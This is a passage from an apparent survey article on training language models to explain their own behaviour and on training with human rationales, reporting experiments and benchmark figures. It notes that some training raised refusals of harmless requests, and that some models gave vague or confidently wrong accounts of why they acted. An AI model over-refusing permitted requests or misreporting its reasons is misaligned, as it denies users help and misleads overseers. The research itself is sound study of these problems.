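Pres and colleagues gave the model the true biases of 50 coins, used the reward on 40 others and kept 10 for testing. On the test coins, *R*², which measures how closely the stated biases match the generated flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model given the true biases of all 90 training coins reached 0.62. The reward therefore replaced the true biases for 40 coins, but the model had already learned to state biases from the other 50.

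The second experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 756 requests that test safety rules. No formula can score agreement on these requests, so the model itself served as a jury whose members followed different ethical theories. A vague rule should divide these jurors more than a precise one.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in the training, then acted as the observer. It predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. In a separate test, Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse under the model's own rule, and Pres and colleagues counted how many it refused.

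| Training | Normalised gain | Refused when its rule said it would |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanation only | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62% |

Training only the explanation made the model far more predictable to an observer who had read its rule. Training only the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, from 15% to 0.5%, while training both cut it to 3.5%. Training only the behaviour also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. A baseline that rewarded good behaviour without showing the jury any rule did slightly better than training only the behaviour on the 62% measure, so the written rule may add little when training changes only the behaviour.

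Explanations can agree with a model's behaviour just because they are vague. Early versions of the model often wrote that they followed the principle "be safe", which is consistent with almost anything. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions in each rule and penalising unnecessary refusals. The training requests must also include some that the model refuses, because Qwen3-8B complied so readily that its rules could not be tested.

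### Behaviour found in real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported less encouraging results for behaviour that nobody had planted. The paper's program samples a model's responses to real user conversations. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out an unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

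In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It claimed that the inputs 10 and 2 give values from 2 to 9, when they give values from 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, so the names had caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They trained one set of models to answer yes-or-no questions about the experiments, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the response, and another set to write the investigator's full explanation.

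With the yes-or-no training, both models learned to predict the effects of edits in new investigations about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversations. They also improved on planted cues, which the training did not target. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that a user's opinion had changed its verdict. Afterwards, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it had not.

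Training on full explanations gave mixed results. Five observers, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the models' explanations. Before training, the explanations did not help. After training, they helped the weak observers but made the strong ones less accurate, because the models confidently described specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. When asked to explain its verdicts, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed them to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had affected the verdict and in 82% of those where it had not. The larger model did better, with its accuracy at attributing answers to cues rising from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus 4.8.

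### Why the studies disagree

The task probably accounts for much of the difference. Hase and Potts's method gained tens of points when there was one planted cue to disclose, but about 2 points on more varied questions. Pres and colleagues' rules only had to predict whether a model would refuse. A real conversation can contain many possible causes of a model's behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues chose unexpected behaviour. They suggest the task may also explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues, whose models classified short, structured descriptions.

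The training signal also differed: the two methods with good results score the model's own explanations against its behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues had models imitate finished reports. These reports contain statements such as "about 97% of the time", describing how often neutral parameter names give the right range. A model can learn to write in this style without knowing what would happen on a new prompt. Yes-or-no training succeeded with data from the same investigations, so the models could evidently learn something about the effects of edits. None of these three studies rewarded explanations of natural behaviour for improving a simulator's predictions, which would be a useful next experiment.

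Results also depend on the simulator. A strong simulator can already predict a lot from the conversation, so an explanation can correct fewer of its predictions and may spoil more. Hase and Potts kept only the varied questions on which the model and simulator disagreed about the correct answer, which left more room for improvement. But the simulator's strength can't be the whole reason results differ, because Mayne and colleagues found gains with fairly capable observers, including Gemini 3 Flash.

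### Which explanations help an observer

People may benefit less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

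Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean the model would call police work dangerous. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the next question.

On the same kind of task, explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The language-model judge agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so a reward based on a language model's predictions may not produce explanations that help people.

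The best form of explanation depends on the task. On these yes-or-no questions, explanations written after the answer helped the language models slightly more than chains of thought did. In their later study of reading comprehension, described in the first section, Hong and Roth found that chains of thought had a large advantage. That study also tested explanations that named the most influential part of the passage, as estimated by altering the text and observing the output. Quoting the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points. Quoting single words changed them by about a point or less, and having GPT-4o mini rewrite the evidence as a fluent sentence raised them by about 2 points.

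### Explaining internal computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of experiments on a model's internals as the reference instead of observed answers. In one type of experiment, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed to Italy. They then trained a model to predict the outcome in words. A second task was to predict how an answer would change if a planted hint were removed.

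| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Each figure is the share of predictions that were right about both whether the answer changed and what it became. Li and colleagues take Qwen3-8B's advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models lack. The hint task is the clearer test because both models receive only text. In the other task, the predictor also receives some of Qwen3-8B's internal activity, which may be harder for a model with different representations to use.

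Other results are weaker. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, and the normalised gain fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, from about 0.30–0.36. Most of the predictive information was therefore available to other models. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of model families as Li's hint experiment and found no privileged access. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that learning to predict more varied behaviour takes more data.

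In Li's method, the explainer also differs from the model it explains, because the reference comes from the original model while training changes the copy that writes the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues tried a penalty that kept the trained model's ordinary responses close to the original's, but it did not improve the predictions.

### When predictability misleads

A simulator may predict correctly from prior knowledge rather than from the explanation. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The simulator must predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This depends on what weight the model would give the bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Comparing against predictions made without the explanation controls for some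 of this knowledge, but the normalised gain becomes unstable when those predictions are nearly always right. Improving from 90 to 92 correct predictions out of 100 gives a gain of 0.2, the same as improving from 40 to 52.

Randomness in the model's answers can make a good explanation look bad. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run should not count as definitive evidence of faithfulness, because both answers and explanations can vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew each model's most likely answer could score at best 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B. The actual scores were both about 0.35, so randomness explained only part of the shortfall.

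A model can also become more predictable by behaving more simply. If it refuses every request, an observer can predict it perfectly with or without an explanation. Measuring the gain from reading the explanation reveals this problem, as it did for Hase and Potts on everyday ethics and law, but it doesn't reveal when a model has adopted a simple, unexpected rule, such as refusing only requests that contain the word "bomb". Reading that rule takes an observer from often wrong to always right, so the gain is high even though the rule is poor. Pres and colleagues warn that their training may similarly discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. In their experiments, accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original model's, but a general knowledge test would not reveal every useful strategy the model had dropped.

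## Comparison with models trained on human rationales

Developers can also pay people to write or mark rationales and train a model on them. Whether this works better than training on answers alone depends on the task and the form of the rationale. On school mathematics, a language model learned more from its own written reasoning than from human solutions.

### Free-text solutions to mathematics problems

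The 7,473 training problems in GSM8K come with human-written solutions, so Phan and colleagues could compare training on these rationales with TRICE, their method for learning from answers. The table shows accuracy on the test problems, first for one answer per problem and then for the most common of 40 sampled answers.

| Training | Single answer | Most common of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, no rationale | 19.4% | – |
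| STaR | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| Human rationales | 58.6% | 73.8% |
| TRICE, started from the model's own examples | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| TRICE, started from human examples | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| Keeping the correct attempts out of four | 77.9% | 87.0% |

Training on human rationales gave three times the accuracy of training on answers alone, but TRICE scored 16 points higher still. Phan and colleagues claim in their abstract that TRICE typically improves accuracy more than STaR or tuning with or without rationales, and these figures are consistent with that. Their discussion also lists rejection sampling, the method in the last row, among the methods that TRICE outperforms, but TRICE did not outperform it on GSM8K. A model can therefore do better than with human rationales without TRICE's more elaborate algorithm, though how it uses its own attempts matters, since STaR did worse than human rationales.

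Phan and colleagues suggest that imitation may put more weight on style than on substance. Suppose a solution has 40 tokens, four of which are the numbers that determine the answer, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.5. The total loss is 27.7 nats, of which 25.0 come from the wording. Training then mostly teaches the model to phrase solutions as the annotator did. A rationale the model wrote is already in its own style, so there is less wording to learn.

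They did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the model has less opportunity to memorise solutions with TRICE, which keeps sampling new ones, than with GSM8K's fixed set. Having the model rephrase the human solutions before training on them would help to separate the two effects.

Phan and colleagues also tested only one medium-sized model, and they tuned its prompt vectors, not its weights. They acknowledge that other model sizes or ways of training might give different results. A model might learn more from human solutions if all its weights were trained. They measured only answers, so the 16-point difference does not show that the model's own rationales contained better reasoning.

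### How much crowd workers explain

Some human rationales contain very little to learn from. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined the CoS-E explanations for CommonsenseQA. One of the researchers sorted all 1,221 explanations in the development set by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer.

| | Gives away the answer | Does not give it away |
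|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.72% | 4.83% |
| Adds none | 44.80% | 43.65% |

Over 88% of the human-written rationales added no background information. For a question about why someone would like a large house, one worker wrote "This word is most relevant". A useful rationale, for a question about a punctured basketball, was "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it".

ECQA is a later collection of explanations for the same questions, covering why the correct choice is right and the others are wrong. Crowd workers who compared the two collections on 120 questions judged that 85.8% of the ECQA explanations added background, compared with 30.0% of those from CoS-E. The CoS-E figure is well above the 12% from the researcher's own sorting, so judges apply different standards for "background". The ECQA explanations also gave away the answer more often (83.3% compared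 with 43.3%).

Sun and colleagues then trained the language model T5 on CommonsenseQA, adding human explanations to the input for 5% of the training questions. They tested it on questions whose CoS-E explanations, also included in the input, added background without giving away the answer. Accuracy was 59.89%, compared with 40.68% for a model trained without explanations. They report this in their abstract as a 47.22% improvement, which is a relative increase measured on only 59 questions.

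Part of the improvement probably comes from training on the same input format used at test time. Across the whole development set, adding CoS-E explanations to the input lowered the accuracy of the model trained without them from 57.00% to 46.11%. Training with explanations improved accuracy only when the model also received them at test time. Without them, it scored 53.78%, compared with 57.00% for the model trained without explanations.

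### Tasks on which written reasons lower accuracy

Even well-written reasoning can be the wrong thing to train on. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and a filter kept those that led to the correct answer. Because a model wrote them, the study is evidence about when written reasoning helps, not about whether people write it better.

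Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The losses came from the content of the rationales. When the experimenters replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone.

They also examined 100 questions that only the model trained without rationales had answered correctly. The other model's reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and only restated the question in 23. For a news story about a computer company postponing a conference, this model reasoned about the company's decisions and chose "Business" instead of "Science/Technology". A short classification like this may not need reasoning, and writing it out can lead the model to a wrong answer.

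Rationales more often improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the predictions into groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

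Here *n* is the number of predictions in a group and *N* the total. A group with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has an error of 0.30. Training with rationales gave a lower error than training on answers alone in 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error fell from 0.506 to 0.059.

Calibration and accuracy improved together, with a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Some of this correlation follows from how calibration error is calculated. If a model gives the same answer all ten times, its confidence is 1 and its calibration error equals its error rate, so any gain in accuracy improves calibration by the same amount. Both gains tended to be larger on tasks that were harder for the model trained on answers alone.

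### Marking the evidence in part of the data

Extractive rationales marked by people show where the evidence is, which labels do not. For example, a passage in the reading-comprehension test MultiRC says that Susan invites all her friends to a party and that she has five friends. A selector trained on labels alone missed the number, and the predictor rejected "5" as the number of people she called. The same model accepted the answer when it received only the words that people had marked. Pruthi and colleagues argued in 2020 that finding evidence needs some direct supervision. This fits the difficulty described in the first section, that many different selections can lead to the same correct label.

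Paranjape and colleagues tested how far partial annotation goes. They trained their sentence selector with human marks on 25% of the training examples, replacing the information penalty with a term that rewards selecting the marked sentences:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid x)}\left[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\right] - \gamma \sum_j \hat{m}_j \log p(m_j \mid x)$$

Here $\hat{m}_j$ is 1 if a person marked sentence *j* and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the weight of the human marks. As written, the new term penalizes missed evidence but not extra sentences. At test time, a fixed limit on the share of sentences selected keeps the selection short.

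The table gives task scores and, in the last two columns, overlap with human rationales in F1.

| Task | Full text | Selector, no marks | Selector, 25% marked | Overlap, no marks | Overlap, 25% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
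| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Results of medical trials | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

With human rationales for a quarter of the data, the selector came within a point of the full-text model on FEVER and MultiRC. The scores show the gap closing on only two of the five tasks, although Paranjape and colleagues conclude that under 25% was enough to close it on most of them. On BoolQ, human rationales lowered the score. On the medical trials, an earlier step had already cut each article to one passage, and only 51.8% of those passages contained the evidence people had marked.

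Much larger gains were possible. A predictor trained and tested only on human rationales scored 85.9 on BoolQ and 76.6 on MultiRC, well above the full-text model. Some of that advantage may come from annotators revealing the label by what they chose to mark. Still, the gap suggests that the main difficulty on these tasks is finding the evidence rather than interpreting it.

Jain and colleagues ran a similar test with human marks on 20%, 50% or 100% of the examples. Their method, FRESH, trains the selector and predictor separately. They mixed the human marks with the automatic importance scores that normally train the selector, which raised the score slightly on medical trials but not on MultiRC. The jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues improved considerably on medical trials, where it had been far behind FRESH, but not on MultiRC.

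The two studies therefore disagree about MultiRC. FRESH had little to gain there because it already scored .67, compared with .68 for the full text, but that cannot explain why the joint model failed to improve from .64. People marked whole sentences in MultiRC. Paranjape and colleagues' selector also chooses whole sentences, while Jain and colleagues' methods choose words, so the human marks may have suited Paranjape and colleagues' selector better.

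### Why a closer match is not always better

The usual objective for training models to imitate human rationales penalizes every mistake equally. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested whether mistakes should be treated equally by giving a trained classifier damaged versions of the human rationales in MultiRC. The classifier scored 68% on full texts and 74% on the complete rationales alone. The rationales kept their advantage over full texts until about 40% of the marked words were removed. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A selector should therefore favor including extra words over leaving out relevant ones.

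Some human rationales also mislead the model. On about a quarter of the MultiRC examples, the classifier gave the wrong label when it saw only the human rationale. It would have classified 27% of those correctly from the full text. In a FEVER example, the claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale leaves out the sentence that names the real parent company, the Wanda Group.

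Carton and colleagues then tried several changes to training. They gave missed evidence up to five times the weight of other mistakes, had the selector choose whole sentences, and let the predictor read the full text with the selected words tagged as important. The table compares the best combination with ordinary training. Each cell gives accuracy, then the F1 score for overlap with human rationales.

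| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on full text | 68.1% / – | 90.2% / – | 89.7% / – |
| Selector, no human rationales | 67.2% / 22.2 | 88.3% / 22.6 | 88.9% / 40.6 |
| Selector, ordinary imitation | 67.0% / 46.5 | 90.7% / 68.4 | 87.8% / 58.7 |
| Best combination | 71.2% / 57.1 | 91.5% / 81.2 | 90.1% / 59.6 |

Ordinary imitation doubled the overlap on MultiRC without improving accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 1.1 points. The best combination beat the full-text classifier on all three datasets, though the 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. On MultiRC, it selected 78% of the marked words, but only 45% of the words it selected were marked.

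These figures are the best of 36 to 72 configurations per dataset, so they overstate typical performance. But averaged across all configurations, giving more weight to missed evidence raised MultiRC accuracy by 1.7 points. Ignoring the rationales that misled the predictor did not help, perhaps because it left less training data.

The winning design also allows unselected words to affect the prediction, because its predictor reads the full text. Its accuracy is evidence that human rationales can improve a classifier, but it doesn't show that a model restricted to its rationale can match one that reads the full text.

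Kamp and colleagues found similarly uneven gains in 2025 when they trained four models to focus their attention on words marked by humans. Average performance improved on 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model, but many of the improvements were not consistent across runs. The clearest benefit was for BERT, whose F1 in recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Training its attention on the marked words may have made BERT rely less on vocabulary specific to the training topics. The other three models did not show the same benefit.

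### Distracting sentences

A selector could protect the predictor from irrelevant text by leaving it out. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by inserting misleading sentences at test time. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried", which has the same structure as the claim but is irrelevant to it. The selectors used Paranjape and colleagues' method, with and without human marks.

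| Model | FEVER, original → attacked | MultiRC, original → attacked | SQuAD, original → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Selector, no human rationales | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Selector, human rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

SQuAD tests finding answers in a passage and is scored in F1, while the other columns give accuracy. Under attack, scores dropped 3 to 9 points more for models trained on human rationales. But those models started higher, so their scores under attack were almost the same as those of models trained without human rationales. Training on human rationales therefore improved performance on ordinary text but did not make the models more robust.

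The selector trained on human marks was also more likely to select misleading sentences. When the misleading sentence came first in a FEVER passage, this selector included it 88% of the time, compared with 56% for the selector trained without marks. A plausible reason is that the evidence people mark often shares words with the claim, so the selector learns to pick sentences containing those words. The misleading sentences were designed to contain them too.

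A simple remedy was to insert two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and train the selector to leave them out. On FEVER, accuracy under attack rose to 87.0% without human rationales and 86.1% with them. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so the model trained on human rationales kept its lead of more than two points there. The remedy needs no annotation, because the positions of the inserted sentences are known.

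### Highlights that people accept

Human marks have their largest and most reliable effect on plausibility, as in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) trained one of BERT's attention heads to focus on the words that annotators had marked in social media posts, and used the head's weights as the explanation. On a score that counts explanations overlapping a human rationale by more than half, the model reached 0.539, compared with 0.130 for an ordinary BERT model from earlier work. Classification hardly changed, with macro F1 at 0.682 compared with 0.674.

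The faithfulness scores were mixed. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417, so deleting the highlighted words affected the prediction slightly less than before. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. Training one head to attend to certain words does not force the rest of the network to base its prediction on them. In one post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, the trained head focused on the dehumanising comparison, as the annotators had, but the model classified the post as merely offensive, while the annotators had labelled it hate speech.

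The effect on fairness was also uneven. The model got better at separating hateful posts that mention a social group from normal posts that do not, so it should miss fewer attacks on such groups. But it got worse at separating toxic from normal posts when both mention a group.

### A few human rationales and a lot of unlabelled text

A middle course is to collect a small number of human rationales and let the model produce the rest. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, used 100 annotated examples for each class and treated the remaining training texts as unlabelled. Their method splits the task in two:

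$$p(y, z \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y)$$

One teacher learns to predict the label, and the other learns to explain a label it is given. Training has three stages:

1. The first teacher trains on the annotated examples, labels the remaining texts, and trains again on its own labels, with more weight on those it was confident about. It repeats this until it stops improving.
2. The second teacher does the same for explanations, using the first teacher's labels.
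3. A single student model trains on the annotated examples and on both teachers' outputs, and learns to write a label followed by an explanation.

The second teacher might ignore the label and write a generic explanation. To discourage this, training sometimes hides the label and then rewards the teacher for being uncertain what to write. This makes the explanation depend on the label, but a template such as "[one thing] cannot be [another]" would also satisfy the requirement.

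The table gives label accuracy and then BLEU against human explanations. ComVE is a task of telling sensible statements from nonsensical ones.

| Training | e-SNLI | ComVE | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples per class | 82.57% / 24.2 | 73.77% / 12.7 | 34.29% / 9.8 |
| The same, with dual teachers | 83.95% / 30.2 | 79.61% / 14.8 | 44.26% / 17.1 |
| All human labels and rationales | 90.44% / 33.8 | 86.20% / 14.5 | 53.60% / 16.3 |

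On average, the method closed 43% of the accuracy gap between models trained on the small and full datasets, and 87% of the gap in BLEU. A few hundred examples were therefore nearly enough to teach the model the style of human explanations, but not to teach it to predict the labels. Since the small dataset also lacks most of the labels, the remaining accuracy gap does not measure the value of human rationales. A developer who already has the labels could skip the first teacher's guesses and use only the second stage.

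Small sets of human rationales also did well in Yang and colleagues' human ratings of T5 and, as starting examples for TRICE, on GSM8K.

### When annotation is worth buying

When a model reasons in free text towards a checkable answer, its own correct attempts are a better starting point than human rationales, as long as it sometimes succeeds. If it almost never succeeds, or if its correct answers come from bad reasoning, a few good human examples can help it start. For simple classification, a developer should first check that training with rationales does not lower accuracy.

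Extractive annotation is more promising when the evidence is a small part of a long text and the selector trained on labels keeps missing it. A developer can test for this in a pilot by having people mark a few hundred examples, training a predictor on both full texts and marked words, and comparing its accuracy on the two. In Carton and colleagues' version of this test, using the marked words improved accuracy a lot on MultiRC and a little on FEVER, and later training on such marks also helped more on MultiRC than on FEVER. On e-SNLI, the predictor was almost perfectly accurate on the marked words, but training on them brought almost no gain, probably because the marks revealed the label.

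A good pilot result is not enough by itself, because Kamp and colleagues found that a related measure, sufficiency, did not predict where training would help. The developer should therefore also train one model on half of the pilot annotations and another on all of them. If the second model is no better, more annotations of the same kind are probably not worth buying. Paranjape and colleagues saw diminishing returns as they added annotations.

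Collecting human rationales can be worthwhile even without a gain in accuracy if users need to see the highlights they would have chosen themselves, as content moderators might. But a predictor that sees only the selected words is a safer choice than more human annotation if users need to know what the model relied on.

The instructions to annotators matter as much as the number of examples. Missing evidence does more damage than extra words, so annotators should mark everything relevant. On hate speech, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results from using every word that any annotator had marked than from using only the words they all marked. Free-text explanations should state the knowledge needed to reach the answer and explain why the alternatives are wrong, as in ECQA.

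The price of human rationales depends mainly on who can mark them. Jain and colleagues paid crowd workers the equivalent of $7.20 an hour to judge rationales. At that rate, marking 6,000 passages at five minutes each would take 500 hours and cost $3,600, or $10,800 with three annotators per passage. Human marks helped their models most on medical trials, but they left that task out of their human study because it requires expert knowledge, and experts would cost far more.
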